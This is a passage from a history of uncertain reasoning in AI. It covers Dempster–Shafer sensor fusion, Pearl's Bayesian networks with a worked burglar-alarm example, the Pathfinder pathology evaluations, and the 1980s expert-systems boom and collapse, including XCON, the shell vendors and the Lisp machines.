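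### Where people used it

SRI International, which had built PROSPECTOR, used the theory to combine reports from sensors. In *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources* (Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler, 1981), each sensor supplies a mass function. The program combines these functions and gives each proposition an interval from its support to its plausibility. It can also extend the result to related propositions that no sensor observes directly. *Evidential Reasoning* (Lowrance and Garvey, 1983) described an implementation for several sensors.

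The theory suits work with sensors because a sensor can often narrow the possibilities without identifying the object, and errors from separate instruments are more likely to be independent than errors from two rules based on the same blood sample. Lowrance (1988), in *Automated Argument Construction*, reported that SRI had successfully applied the approach to computer vision, intelligence analysis, and combining sensor data. That is the developers' own judgment, and it does not show whether a simpler formula would have worked as well.

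Medical expert systems were slower to adopt Dempster–Shafer theory. Leonard Friedman of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who wrote the third Vancouver paper, had suggested using it in programs like MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. Gordon and Shortliffe considered MYCIN an excellent place to try it, but had not yet done so in 1984. Nobody therefore knew whether the theory's numbers would have changed MYCIN's prescriptions, and Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment gave reason to doubt that they would. Researchers later tested the theory against other methods on pathology cases.

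By 1986 even Zadeh, in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, reported that many AI researchers were interested in the theory as a promising method for expert systems, though he found the published accounts "hard to master". Shafer's colleagues at the University of Kansas used it in expert systems for financial auditing, where much of the evidence is not statistical. A later program by Lowrance, which combines analysts' arguments using Dempster's rule and discounts unreliable ones, became widely used in US federal intelligence agencies. Liu and Yager also list network security and target tracking among the theory's applications.

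## 1982–1992: Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought AI researchers had given up on probability too soon. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he attacked the "myth" that a respectable program for inexact reasoning has to break some of the rules of probability. Over the next few years, he and others developed the Bayesian network, which lets a program calculate a large set of probabilities from a much smaller one, without assuming that all findings are independent.

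Pearl observed in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986) that people may be reluctant to estimate how probable one fact makes another, but can usually tell at once whether the two are related. They are also confident about whether a third fact accounts for the relation. Pearl therefore had the specialist draw a graph of these relationships first and supply the probabilities afterward. The relationships remain part of the model even if the specialist estimates the probabilities carelessly.

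Heckerman credits earlier versions of such graphs to Wright in 1921, Good in 1961 and Rousseau in 1968. Szolovits and Pauker add that geneticists studying inbred families published equivalent methods of calculation in 1975, but computer scientists were long unaware of them.

In 1985 Pearl used the new name in the title of a conference paper, *Bayesian Networks*. Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability*, published the same year, argued that probability theory was sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty if people used it correctly. Cheeseman treated a probability as a measure of belief, so an expert could supply one for a case without frequency data. Many critics of probability theory assumed that a probability was a frequency, which would restrict it to events that repeat.

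That August, researchers met in Los Angeles for the first workshop on uncertainty in AI. ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers. Heckerman presented his reinterpretation of certainty factors there, and Shafer gave a paper. The workshop grew into an annual conference. In 1988, Pearl set out the theory in his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. But at each of the first three workshops, according to Heckerman, someone argued that the choice of method made little difference to how well a large system performed. Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment had suggested that the precision of MYCIN's numbers also made little difference.

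### The network and its missing arrows

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable, such as whether an alarm has sounded. An arrow from one node to another means that the second may depend directly on the first, which is called its parent. No path along the arrows may return to its starting point. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

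Heckerman drew such a network for Mr. Holmes and his burglar alarm. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm, the alarm has arrows to the two calls, and earthquake has an arrow to the radio report. The network needs these 12 numbers:

| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | any | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | any | 0.0003 |
| Alarm sounds | neither burglary nor earthquake | 0.01 |
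| Alarm sounds | burglary only | 0.95 |
| Alarm sounds | earthquake only | 0.2 |
| Alarm sounds | both | 0.96 |
| Radio reports an earthquake | no earthquake | 0.0002 |
| Radio reports an earthquake | earthquake | 0.9 |
| Watson calls | no alarm | 0.4 |
| Watson calls | alarm | 0.8 |
| Gibbons calls | no alarm | 0.04 |
| Gibbons calls | alarm | 0.4 |

Six yes-or-no variables have 64 possible combinations, so a full table would need 63 numbers. The network supplies all of them through its factorization, which multiplies one entry from each node's table:

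P(burglary, earthquake, alarm, radio, Watson, Gibbons) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm given burglary and earthquake) × P(radio given earthquake) × P(Watson given alarm) × P(Gibbons given alarm).

For example, the probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm, no radio report and calls from both neighbors is 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.00003. The network needs fewer numbers than the full probability table, and the difference grows quickly as variables are added. If 30 yes-or-no variables have at most three parents each, the network needs no more than 240 numbers, while the full table has more than a billion.

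The network needs fewer probabilities because of its missing arrows. No arrow runs from burglary to Watson's call because, once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning whether there was a burglary doesn't change the probability that Watson calls. Likewise, the two calls are conditionally independent given the alarm, but if Holmes doesn't know whether it sounded, one call makes the other more probable. Idiot Bayes is the special case in which every symptom has an arrow from the disease and none from another symptom.

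Burglary and earthquake behave the opposite way because they cause the same effect. They start out independent but become dependent once Holmes learns that the alarm has sounded, or learns of one of its effects, such as a call. Pearl gave a general rule for reading these relationships from the graph without arithmetic.

The number of arrows a network needs depends on their direction. Pearl's example is a detector that responds if any of several tossed coins lands heads. With arrows from the coins to the detector, ten coins need ten arrows. If the builder starts with the detector and then adds the coins, every pair of nodes needs an arrow, 55 in all, because the coins are no longer independent once the detector's state is known. Networks are usually simplest when their arrows run from cause to effect, and specialists also find probabilities easier to estimate in that direction.

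### What the network concludes about the burglary

If the alarm is sounding, the probability that both neighbors call is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If it is silent, the probability is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. A burglary sets off the alarm 95 percent of the time, so the probability of both calls after a burglary is

0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.305.

Without a burglary, the alarm sounds about 1 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.019 for the calls. The calls are therefore about 16 times more probable if there has been a burglary. They raise the odds of a burglary from 1 to 9,999 to about 16 to 9,999, a probability of 0.0016.

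When Holmes hears about the earthquake on the radio, the network revises every variable:

| | Before any evidence | After both calls | After the calls and the radio report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Earthquake | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.84 |
| Burglary | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |

The alarm becomes more probable and the burglary less probable, a result MYCIN's rules could not produce. Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983), wrote that the radio announcement "explains away" the alarm. The effect follows from the arrows and the 12 probabilities, so no one has to write a rule connecting earthquakes with burglaries. If the calls from Watson and Gibbons had given Holmes no information about the alarm, the radio report would have left the probability of burglary at 0.0001.

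The rule-based version gave burglary a certainty factor (CF) of 0.94 after the two calls. This differs from the probability of 0.0016 because a CF measures a change in belief, while a probability measures the resulting belief. Heckerman's formula converts a likelihood ratio of 16 into a CF of 15/16, or about 0.94, so the calls carry the same weight as evidence in both versions. Someone who mistook the CF for a probability would think a burglary almost certain when its chance was about 1 in 600.

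The two versions give different results once the radio report arrives. The rules raise the CF to 0.9875, which corresponds to 80 times the original odds of burglary. In the network, the odds rise to only about 6 times their original value, which corresponds to a CF of 0.83. The individual rules don't explain the difference, since their strengths closely match the network's probabilities. For example, Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm is sounding, which matches his rule's CF of 0.5.

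### Passing messages

A program can answer any question about a small network by adding up the relevant products, as in the alarm example. This is impossible for large networks because they have too many combinations. Pearl's solution was to let each node calculate its own probabilities from messages from its neighbors.

He illustrated this with a murder with three suspects. The variables are the killer, the last person to hold the weapon, and the fingerprint evidence. The probability of having held the weapon last is 0.8 for the killer and 0.1 for each of the other two suspects. Suppose other testimony gives the three suspects probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having held it last, and the laboratory reports that the prints match them to degrees of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The node for the last holder multiplies the two lists term by term to get 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, then rescales the results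 to add up to 1, giving 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07.

The node must also tell the killer's node what the fingerprints imply. If the first suspect is the killer, the evidence has a weight of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The weights for the other two are 0.61 and 0.54. They are closer together than the laboratory's figures because the fingerprints may not be the killer's.

Sending messages in both directions could create a feedback loop. A stronger belief in a disease makes a symptom more probable, and if that in turn strengthened belief in the disease, both would keep rising indefinitely. Pearl avoided this by making each node keep the support from its causes separate from the support from its effects. A message to a neighbor leaves out whatever that neighbor contributed. MYCIN's single number for the alarm had combined both kinds of support.

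The 1982 method worked for trees, in which a variable has at most one direct cause. Kim and Pearl extended it to networks where variables can have several causes, as long as only one route connects any two variables. Holmes's network meets this condition. The messages settle in at most as many steps as there are links in the longest path, and the resulting probabilities are exact.

### Networks with loops

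Suppose an earthquake also makes Watson more likely to phone, even if the alarm is silent. The network now needs a direct arrow from earthquake to Watson's call, in addition to the route through the alarm. Simple message passing can count the same evidence twice because it arrives by both routes.

In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method for such networks that arranges overlapping groups of variables in a tree. In the revised alarm network, one group would contain burglary, earthquake and alarm, and its neighbor would contain earthquake, alarm and Watson's call. The groups exchange messages about the variables they share, so the program treats the evidence about earthquake and alarm jointly. The answers are exact, but each group needs a table with an entry for every combination of its variables' values. A group of 20 yes-or-no variables needs more than a million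 entries.

Another approach, cutset conditioning, breaks a loop by assuming a value for one of its variables. The program could calculate the answer once assuming an earthquake and once assuming none, then average the two results, weighting each by the probability of its assumption. Each additional yes-or-no variable the program has to fix doubles the number of calculations. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* describes how the developers of a medical program combined the two approaches. The grouping method was already fast enough, but they could make it faster by using their network's structure.

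No method is likely to be fast for every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also provide efficient solutions to a large class of problems that have no known ones. One is deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. A network can represent the formula by giving each of the formula's variables an even chance of being true and adding nodes that compute whether the whole formula is true. The probability that the formula is true is then above zero exactly when some combination of values satisfies it.

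Cooper's result concerns the hardest cases. Szolovits and Pauker considered exact calculation practical for networks with few loops. For other networks, a program could generate many random samples and count the outcomes, which was relatively fast but could not guarantee accuracy.

### Pathfinder and the first comparison

Pathfinder was a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Pathologists examined a slice of tissue under a microscope and entered what they saw, and Pathfinder listed the possible diseases with their probabilities. General pathologists needed this help. In a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, specialists had to change as many as 65 percent of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. If a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis, the patient goes without cancer treatment and may die.

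Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how it moved from one method to another. The first version used logical rules without numbers, and its irrelevant questions frustrated the expert, Bharat Nathwani. The team also considered fuzzy sets, which represent vague terms such as "rare". One specialist called a certain cell rare if a sample contained one to five, while another allowed up to ten. The team decided it was better to have the specialists agree on definitions.

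The next version used a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory, and Nathwani was satisfied with its diagnoses. Without telling him, his colleagues later switched the program to Idiot Bayes, which they called "simple Bayes". After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman then ran a formal test, which he reported in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). He chose 26 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, no two with the same diagnosis. A pathology resident examined the slides and entered the findings. Three methods then calculated the probabilities of the diseases from the same estimates, which Nathwani had supplied:

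- Simple Bayes assumed that findings were independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumed that they were independent given the absence of each disease. It is closely related to MYCIN's formula for combining rules.
- The team's own simplified version of Dempster–Shafer theory combined support for each disease separately.

Heckerman left out two cases in which the findings confused Nathwani and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

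Nathwani rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10 by how well they matched his own beliefs, with the methods presented in random order. Heckerman also estimated how much harm each method's leading diagnosis would do to a patient, compared with the best diagnosis according to Nathwani's probabilities. He measured harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

To put different mistakes on this scale, Nathwani imagined having one disease while his doctors believed he had another. He stated the risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape that situation. For minor harms he gave a price instead, such as $100 to avoid several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, or 10 micromorts at his rate of $10 each.

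| Method | Mean rating, 0 to 10 | Mean harm from misdiagnosis, in micromorts | Best diagnosis chosen, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 831 | 17 |
| Simplified Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 |

Measured by the means, which give more weight to common diseases, using the Dempster–Shafer version instead of simple Bayes would raise a patient's risk of death by nearly one percentage point. This refutes the claim that the choice of method never matters in a large system. But it is weak evidence against Dempster–Shafer theory in general, because this version had serious defects of its own. The program did not change its degree of belief in a disease when an observation ruled that disease out, and it counted each disease's starting probability again with every finding.

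The results for simple Bayes and MYCIN's formula were closer. Nathwani rated simple Bayes higher, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and the two methods had the same estimated harm. A later summary, *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, reports that simple Bayes did "considerably better" than certainty factors, which fits the ratings but not the estimated harm. The test also left out MYCIN's chains of rules and its 0.2 threshold, and the odds-likelihood method used probabilities instead of an expert's certainty factors.

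Heckerman noticed that the odds-likelihood method usually gave less decisive answers than simple Bayes. Suppose three diseases are equally probable at first, and each of ten findings occurs in 80 percent of patients with the first disease, 60 percent with the second and 20 percent with the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. The odds-likelihood method gives the first disease only 0.57 and the second 0.43. Each finding is more common with the second disease than with the other two on average, so under this method it raises the odds of the second disease as well as the first.

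Simple Bayes counts related findings more than once and so becomes too confident. The odds-likelihood method's tendency to flatten the probabilities was an error, but it sometimes helped by partly offsetting this overconfidence. Nathwani preferred the method's answers in 5 of the 24 cases. Both methods relied on false independence assumptions, which a full network could still correct.

### Obtaining 75,000 probabilities

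Shortliffe remained cautious about the new methods. In his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), he recalled that most of the work on them had been theoretical. He thought the practical objections of the 1970s would stand until someone built and tested a large, effective system.

Pathfinder was large enough for such a test, with more than 60 diseases and more than 100 features visible under a microscope. Heckerman and Nathwani first tried to draw the whole network directly and failed, because they could not judge which of so many features were independent. Heckerman then devised the similarity network, which divides the work into comparisons between similar diseases. For each pair, the expert draws a small network containing only the features that help tell them apart. A simple procedure then combines these drawings into one network. Drawing the Pathfinder network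 this way took about 35 hours.

The complete network needed 74,854 probabilities. Heckerman reduced the work with a second device, the partition, which groups diseases that have the same probabilities for a given feature. The expert estimates those probabilities once for the group. Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 numbers, fewer than the 16,620 he had given for the simple Bayes version.

Building the simple version of Pathfinder took about 48 hours, and the full network took about 85. Much of the old objection that such systems needed too many probabilities therefore no longer held, at least for a field with one committed expert. Pathfinder also had an easier task than a general diagnostic program. Two diseases almost never occur in the same part of a lymph node, so its network could treat the diseases as mutually exclusive.

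The quality of the estimates was still a problem. Some of the probabilities were as small as one in a million, and measuring them all would have been very expensive. Zeros were especially dangerous, because once a finding has reduced a disease's probability to zero, no later evidence can raise it. Nathwani had said that clusters of a certain cell never appeared in most of the diseases, but while testing the program he saw small numbers of them in unexpected places. According to *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, incorrect zeros caused 10 percent of cases to be misdiagnosed.

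Changing the network could also introduce errors. If necrosis, or dead tissue, is always present in a disease, the expert does not need to estimate how another feature behaves when necrosis is absent. If he later decides that necrosis can be absent, he has to remember to add those estimates. One such oversight made the finished program perform worse in a test case.

### How much the full network helped

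In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the full network with simple Bayes on 53 new cases, which had again been referred to Nathwani. A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entered the findings. Nathwani saw her list and rated both sets of probabilities without knowing which program had produced each set.

| | Simple Bayes | Full network |
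|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Mean harm from misdiagnosis, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Best diagnosis chosen, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |

The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the difference in harm is less certain (p = 0.08). The full network made only three fewer errors, and the average harm depended on how serious those few errors were. The standard deviation for simple Bayes was 1,684 micromorts, so large that a single case must have caused nearly half of its total harm or more.

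Heckerman and Nathwani also calculated whether the improvement was worth the extra work. By then Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the reduction in harm was worth about $6,000 per patient. The network had taken about 40 extra hours to build. At a combined rate of $400 an hour, that work would pay for itself after three patients. The calculation assumes that a pathologist always accepts the program's diagnosis.

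Only part of the full network's advantage came from better handling of dependence. Its rating was more than 1.5 points higher than the simple version's in 12 cases and lower by that much in three. In only three of the 12, the network did better directly because it allowed for a dependence between findings that the pathologist had reported. In five others, the network had helped Nathwani make better estimates. For example, the color of a large cell depends on its type. For the simple version, he had to estimate the color for each disease by averaging over cell types in his head. The network let him estimate the types first and then the color for each type. In some cases the improvement came from partitions or from what he had learned since building the earlier version.

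The diagnosis improved in one case because the network divided a disease into two subtypes. One subtype always shows necrosis, and the other never shows large numbers of plasma cells, a type of immune cell, so a patient with many plasma cells and no necrosis has neither. The simple version treated the subtypes as one disease that could occur with many plasma cells or without necrosis, and wrongly kept it on the list of possible diagnoses. Charniak's intermediate conditions were a similar remedy.

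The trial scored each program by how closely it agreed with Nathwani's own judgment, given the same list of findings. Heckerman and Nathwani had good reason not to use the patient's true disease as the standard, because in a separate study they found that nonspecialists overlooked or misidentified so many features that the errors completely hid the difference between the two programs. A pathologist in an ordinary hospital could benefit more from recognizing features on the slide more accurately than from a program that combined the findings better.

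### Early uses

Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder, ran on ordinary MS-DOS computers and came with a videodisc of images to help users recognize features. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in 1988, before the full network was ready. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, and there were versions for other tissues, including breast, bone and skin.

Other medical programs returned to probability. NESTOR, which Cooper had described in his 1984 thesis, diagnosed endocrine disorders, and MUNIN diagnosed muscle diseases. Researchers also began converting the knowledge in Internist's successor, QMR, into probabilistic form. Shortliffe reported in 1991 that engineers had recently used Heckerman's partitions outside medicine, in systems for repairing jet engines and for finding the causes of inefficiency in gas turbines at power plants.

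By 1992 Heckerman and colleagues had added the latest version of Pathfinder to Intellipath. They were preparing clinical trials, with funding from the National Cancer Institute, to find out whether pathologists who used the program made better diagnoses than those who did not.

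## 1980–1993: the market for expert systems and its collapse

Expert systems became a business while researchers were still arguing about how the programs should handle uncertainty. In January 1980, the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using one regularly in its manufacturing. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who wrote it, called it R1, and DEC called it XCON. The program became the industry's standard example of an expert system that saved money. Over the next few years, investors backed dozens of companies that sold expert-system tools and special computers to run them, and governments in Japan, the United States and Europe paid for large research programs.

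### How XCON worked

DEC let customers choose the parts for a VAX-11/780 computer, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete, add any missing parts and work out where everything went. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for this job and failed. The manager responsible doubted that an expert system would do better and at first offered no money. McDermott built a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months. After he demonstrated it in April 1979, DEC agreed to support the work.

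XCON chains forward from the customer's order. Its working memory starts with descriptions of the parts ordered. On each cycle, the program finds every rule whose conditions match items in that memory, chooses one and carries out its actions. These actions change the memory, so different rules may match on the next cycle. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) analyzed 20 sample runs. The average order had 88 components and took 1,056 cycles, or about two and a half minutes of computing time.

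Each rule belongs to a subtask, such as assigning power supplies. One rule applies when a module is already in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for the module's power supply, and a supply is available. The rule then puts the supply in that space. If no supply is left, another rule adds one to the order. A third rule covers modules that connect the computer to its Unibus, a data channel for peripheral devices. These modules also need a particular regulator, so the rule installs both the supply and the regulator. When this rule and the first rule both match, the program applies the more specific one. An engineer could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule, without changing the general rule.

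XCON carried out its subtasks in a fixed sequence. It first looked for serious faults in the order, then filled the main cabinets, the expansion cabinets and the connection panels, and finally planned the floor layout and the cables. With this sequence, decisions rarely affected earlier ones, so the program almost never had to undo a step. The exception was fitting circuit boards into the Unibus boxes, which is a packing problem. XCON's first arrangement of the boards was acceptable on 18 of the 20 sample orders, and on the other two it needed three attempts.

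XCON used no certainty factors, probabilities or other measures of belief. Its rules consisted only of conditions and actions, and a condition either matched or did not. The job involved little uncertainty because a board either fits a slot or does not, the order listed the parts, and a database held about eight properties for each of the 420 available components.

### Accuracy and savings

In October and November 1979, six DEC experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these involved details that DEC's human configurers did not normally work out. Experts then examined more than 300 further orders and rejected nine of the configurations, about 3 percent. The experts were checking answers against known engineering constraints, so they had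 much less room than MYCIN's judges to disagree about what was correct.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. DEC had a financial interest in the technology's reputation, having bought a tenth of an expert-system company in 1984.

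### Keeping XCON up to date

The prototype could configure simple orders correctly, and McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 the program had grown to about 750 rules, three times its original size. Most of the new rules dealt with special situations. DEC's experts could describe the usual procedure clearly but could not list the exceptions when asked. They noticed a missing condition only when they saw a bad configuration. They would then "look at me strangely", McDermott wrote, and ask how the program could have done such a thing.

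In April 1980 the program had 772 rules. Of these, 480 contained knowledge about configuring computers, and the rest did general jobs such as counting parts and printing the results. McDermott found the program easy to change at that stage. To fix an error, he located the rule responsible, asked an expert what should have happened, and usually split the rule in two by adding a condition to a copy. Side effects mostly stayed within the same subtask.

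This became harder as DEC brought out new products that the program had to cover. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was increasingly difficult to change, and DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had designed.

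By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, although the first version of XCON had taken less than one person-year to develop. The staffing figure, cited in Communications of the ACM, comes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an account by members of DEC's team. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, well below the savings DEC claimed. Few other companies had an application valuable enough to support a group of that size.

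### The companies that sold shells

*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) traces the industry's history from press reports and more than twenty interviews. Four companies that sold expert system shells became known as the "Gang of Four". Together they had raised about $72 million by 1986.

| Company | Founded | Main product | Funding by 1986 | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | ART | $15 million | Lockheed, Ford |
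| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE | $29 million | Public shareholders |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | S.1 | $17 million | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft | $11 million | DEC, Texas Instruments, Boeing |

Three of the four came out of the universities that had built the first expert systems. Feigenbaum helped found both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, and McDermott was one of four Carnegie Mellon scientists who founded Carnegie Group. Two of PROSPECTOR's developers, Peter Hart and Richard Duda, started another company, Syntelligence, in 1983. Hart later recalled that new companies seemed to appear about once a week.

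Customers who bought a shell still had to supply the rules. IntelliCorp's KEE cost about $60,000, and Teknowledge's smaller M.1, which ran on a personal computer, cost $12,000. Teknowledge demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. An analyst who followed these companies recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the program had about 40 rules. When he suggested a more serious demonstration, the company said it lacked the resources.

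Many customers could not build a working system without help. IntelliCorp ran training courses, but its own engineers built most of the successful KEE applications or worked closely with the customers who did. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half of its revenue from services and only a quarter from software. Custom work brought in 90 percent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986.

Some of the resulting systems were valuable. Inference built the Authorizer's Assistant for American Express, to help staff decide whether to approve unusual credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. One published estimate put American Express's annual return on its investment at 45 to 67 percent from productivity gains alone. Northwest Orient was developing a KEE program to get the best price for each airline seat, but it dropped the project after merging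 with another airline. At a conference in 1984, a United Airlines employee said that the company's own pricing system brought in more than $100 million a year. An analyst in the audience assumed the speaker had misspoken, but others believed the figure.

### How large the boom was

Estimates of the expert systems market vary widely. A *Business Week* report that Phillips cites put sales at $74 million in 1985 and gave a forecast of $800 million for 1990. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985. The two 1985 figures do not necessarily conflict, since large companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors were also developing systems for their own use, and vendors' sales would not include that work.

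The forecasts for AI as a whole were higher still. In 1986 *Financial World* magazine predicted a market of $2 billion by 1990, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little predicted $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at about $400 million, but warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. Even allowing for a large error, the industry fell far short of both forecasts.

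### How common certainty factors were

Software Memories calls Teknowledge "basically the company that commercialized EMYCIN", the Stanford shell that included MYCIN's certainty factors. IntelliCorp's founders got the idea of selling a shell from EMYCIN, but they designed KEE mainly for describing objects and their relationships and gave it only a simple rule engine. Senator describes Inference's ART as a derivative of OPS5, a later version of the language in which McDermott had written XCON. Rules in that language had conditions and actions but no built-in number for their strength, although a programmer could store one as ordinary data.

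There seems to be no survey of how many working systems used certainty factors. Heckerman's statement that they became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems shows that they were widely available, but not how many customers needed them. Even in EMYCIN they were optional.

The kind of work a system did gives some indication of whether it had to handle uncertainty. Phillips lists the common uses as configuration, scheduling, classification, interpretation and diagnosis. Diagnosing a faulty machine, like diagnosing a patient, often involves reasoning from inconclusive signs. Configuring or scheduling usually means finding an arrangement that satisfies known constraints, as XCON did. Many diagnostic systems therefore probably used certainty factors or something similar, and many other systems probably did not, but the proportions are unknown.

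### Lisp machines

Most AI researchers in the United States wrote their programs in Lisp, which ordinary computers ran slowly. Lisp attaches a tag to each item of data to show its type, and checking the tags takes extra work on an ordinary processor. Lisp programs also needed a lot of memory by 1970s standards. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and their colleagues designed a computer for Lisp and had a prototype by 1974. They eventually built about thirty, and by 1980 other laboratories wanted them too.

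Members of the group went into business that year as two rival companies, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. The machines had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools when most computers still displayed only lines of text. Texas Instruments and Xerox soon entered the market. The makers of shells depended on these machines at first. KEE ran on Symbolics and Xerox computers, and Inference wrote the original ART for Symbolics machines.

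Press reports put the market for Lisp hardware at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, though the two figures may not cover the same products. Symbolics had 58 percent of the 1986 market, LMI 13 percent, Texas Instruments 12 percent and Xerox 9 percent. Some buyers were companies that had heard about AI but did not know what to do with the machines.

### Japan's project and the American response

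Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1981 as a joint effort by government, industry and universities. Its planners hoped to make artificial intelligence practical by 1992, with computers that people could address in ordinary language. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a serious threat to the American computer industry. Feigenbaum called for a national response, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He was a founder of two companies that sold such systems and stood to gain from the program.

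The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began its Strategic Computing program in 1983. It promised Congress direct military uses, and one of the test cases was a self-driving land vehicle. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, computer vision and language were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster hardware. Phillips, drawing on an interview with Inference's co-founder Chuck Williams, reports that the program gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI. Those firms were likely customers for shells and Lisp machines. Britain started its own program, Alvey, and European countries started a joint one, ESPRIT.

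### 1984–1986: warnings during the boom

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at its 1984 meeting. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor (not the McDermott who wrote XCON), said he felt "deep unease" about what people expected of the field. He described a worst case for the next five years, which he considered unlikely. DARPA's vehicles would fail and Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, every start-up would go under, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

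Business was still growing at that point. Symbolics went public in November 1984, and Teknowledge followed in March 1986 at 81 times its annual earnings. Press coverage changed from month to month. In early 1985 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that AI was out of favor with venture capitalists, but in August it named AI as one of the areas most likely to grow fast. Bobrow and colleagues' 1986 warning about unrealistic expectations included guidelines for choosing suitable applications and managing the work, based on a review of actual projects.

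By the end of 1985, Teknowledge had decided that most customers did not want Lisp. It announced that it would rewrite its products in C, which corporate computer departments commonly used. This annoyed many people in the AI community, though most of Teknowledge's competitors eventually did the same.

### 1987–1993: the collapse

The hardware companies were the first to fail. LMI filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987, after raising about $40 million from investors. Its only products in demand had been its computers and a process-control program called PICON, and the PICON team had left the previous summer to start their own company.

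Symbolics was in trouble the same year. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well enough for many users and cost about half as much. Symbolics machines were still better for programming, but by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one. The price of a Symbolics computer had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. The company laid off staff, and in 1988 its chairman and president both resigned after a dispute over whether to design new hardware. It also had ten-year leases, signed in 1986, on offices it no longer needed.

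Government funding was also shrinking. Several AI companies ran into difficulty in early 1987 as federal agencies lost interest in funding their projects. At the end of that year, DARPA ended its autonomous land vehicle project. Work on speech recognition had gone well, but other parts of Strategic Computing had disappointed, and the agency also faced budget cuts. Its leaders shifted computer research funding toward high-performance numerical computing. Phillips notes that DARPA's research spending alone had made up a large part of the AI market.

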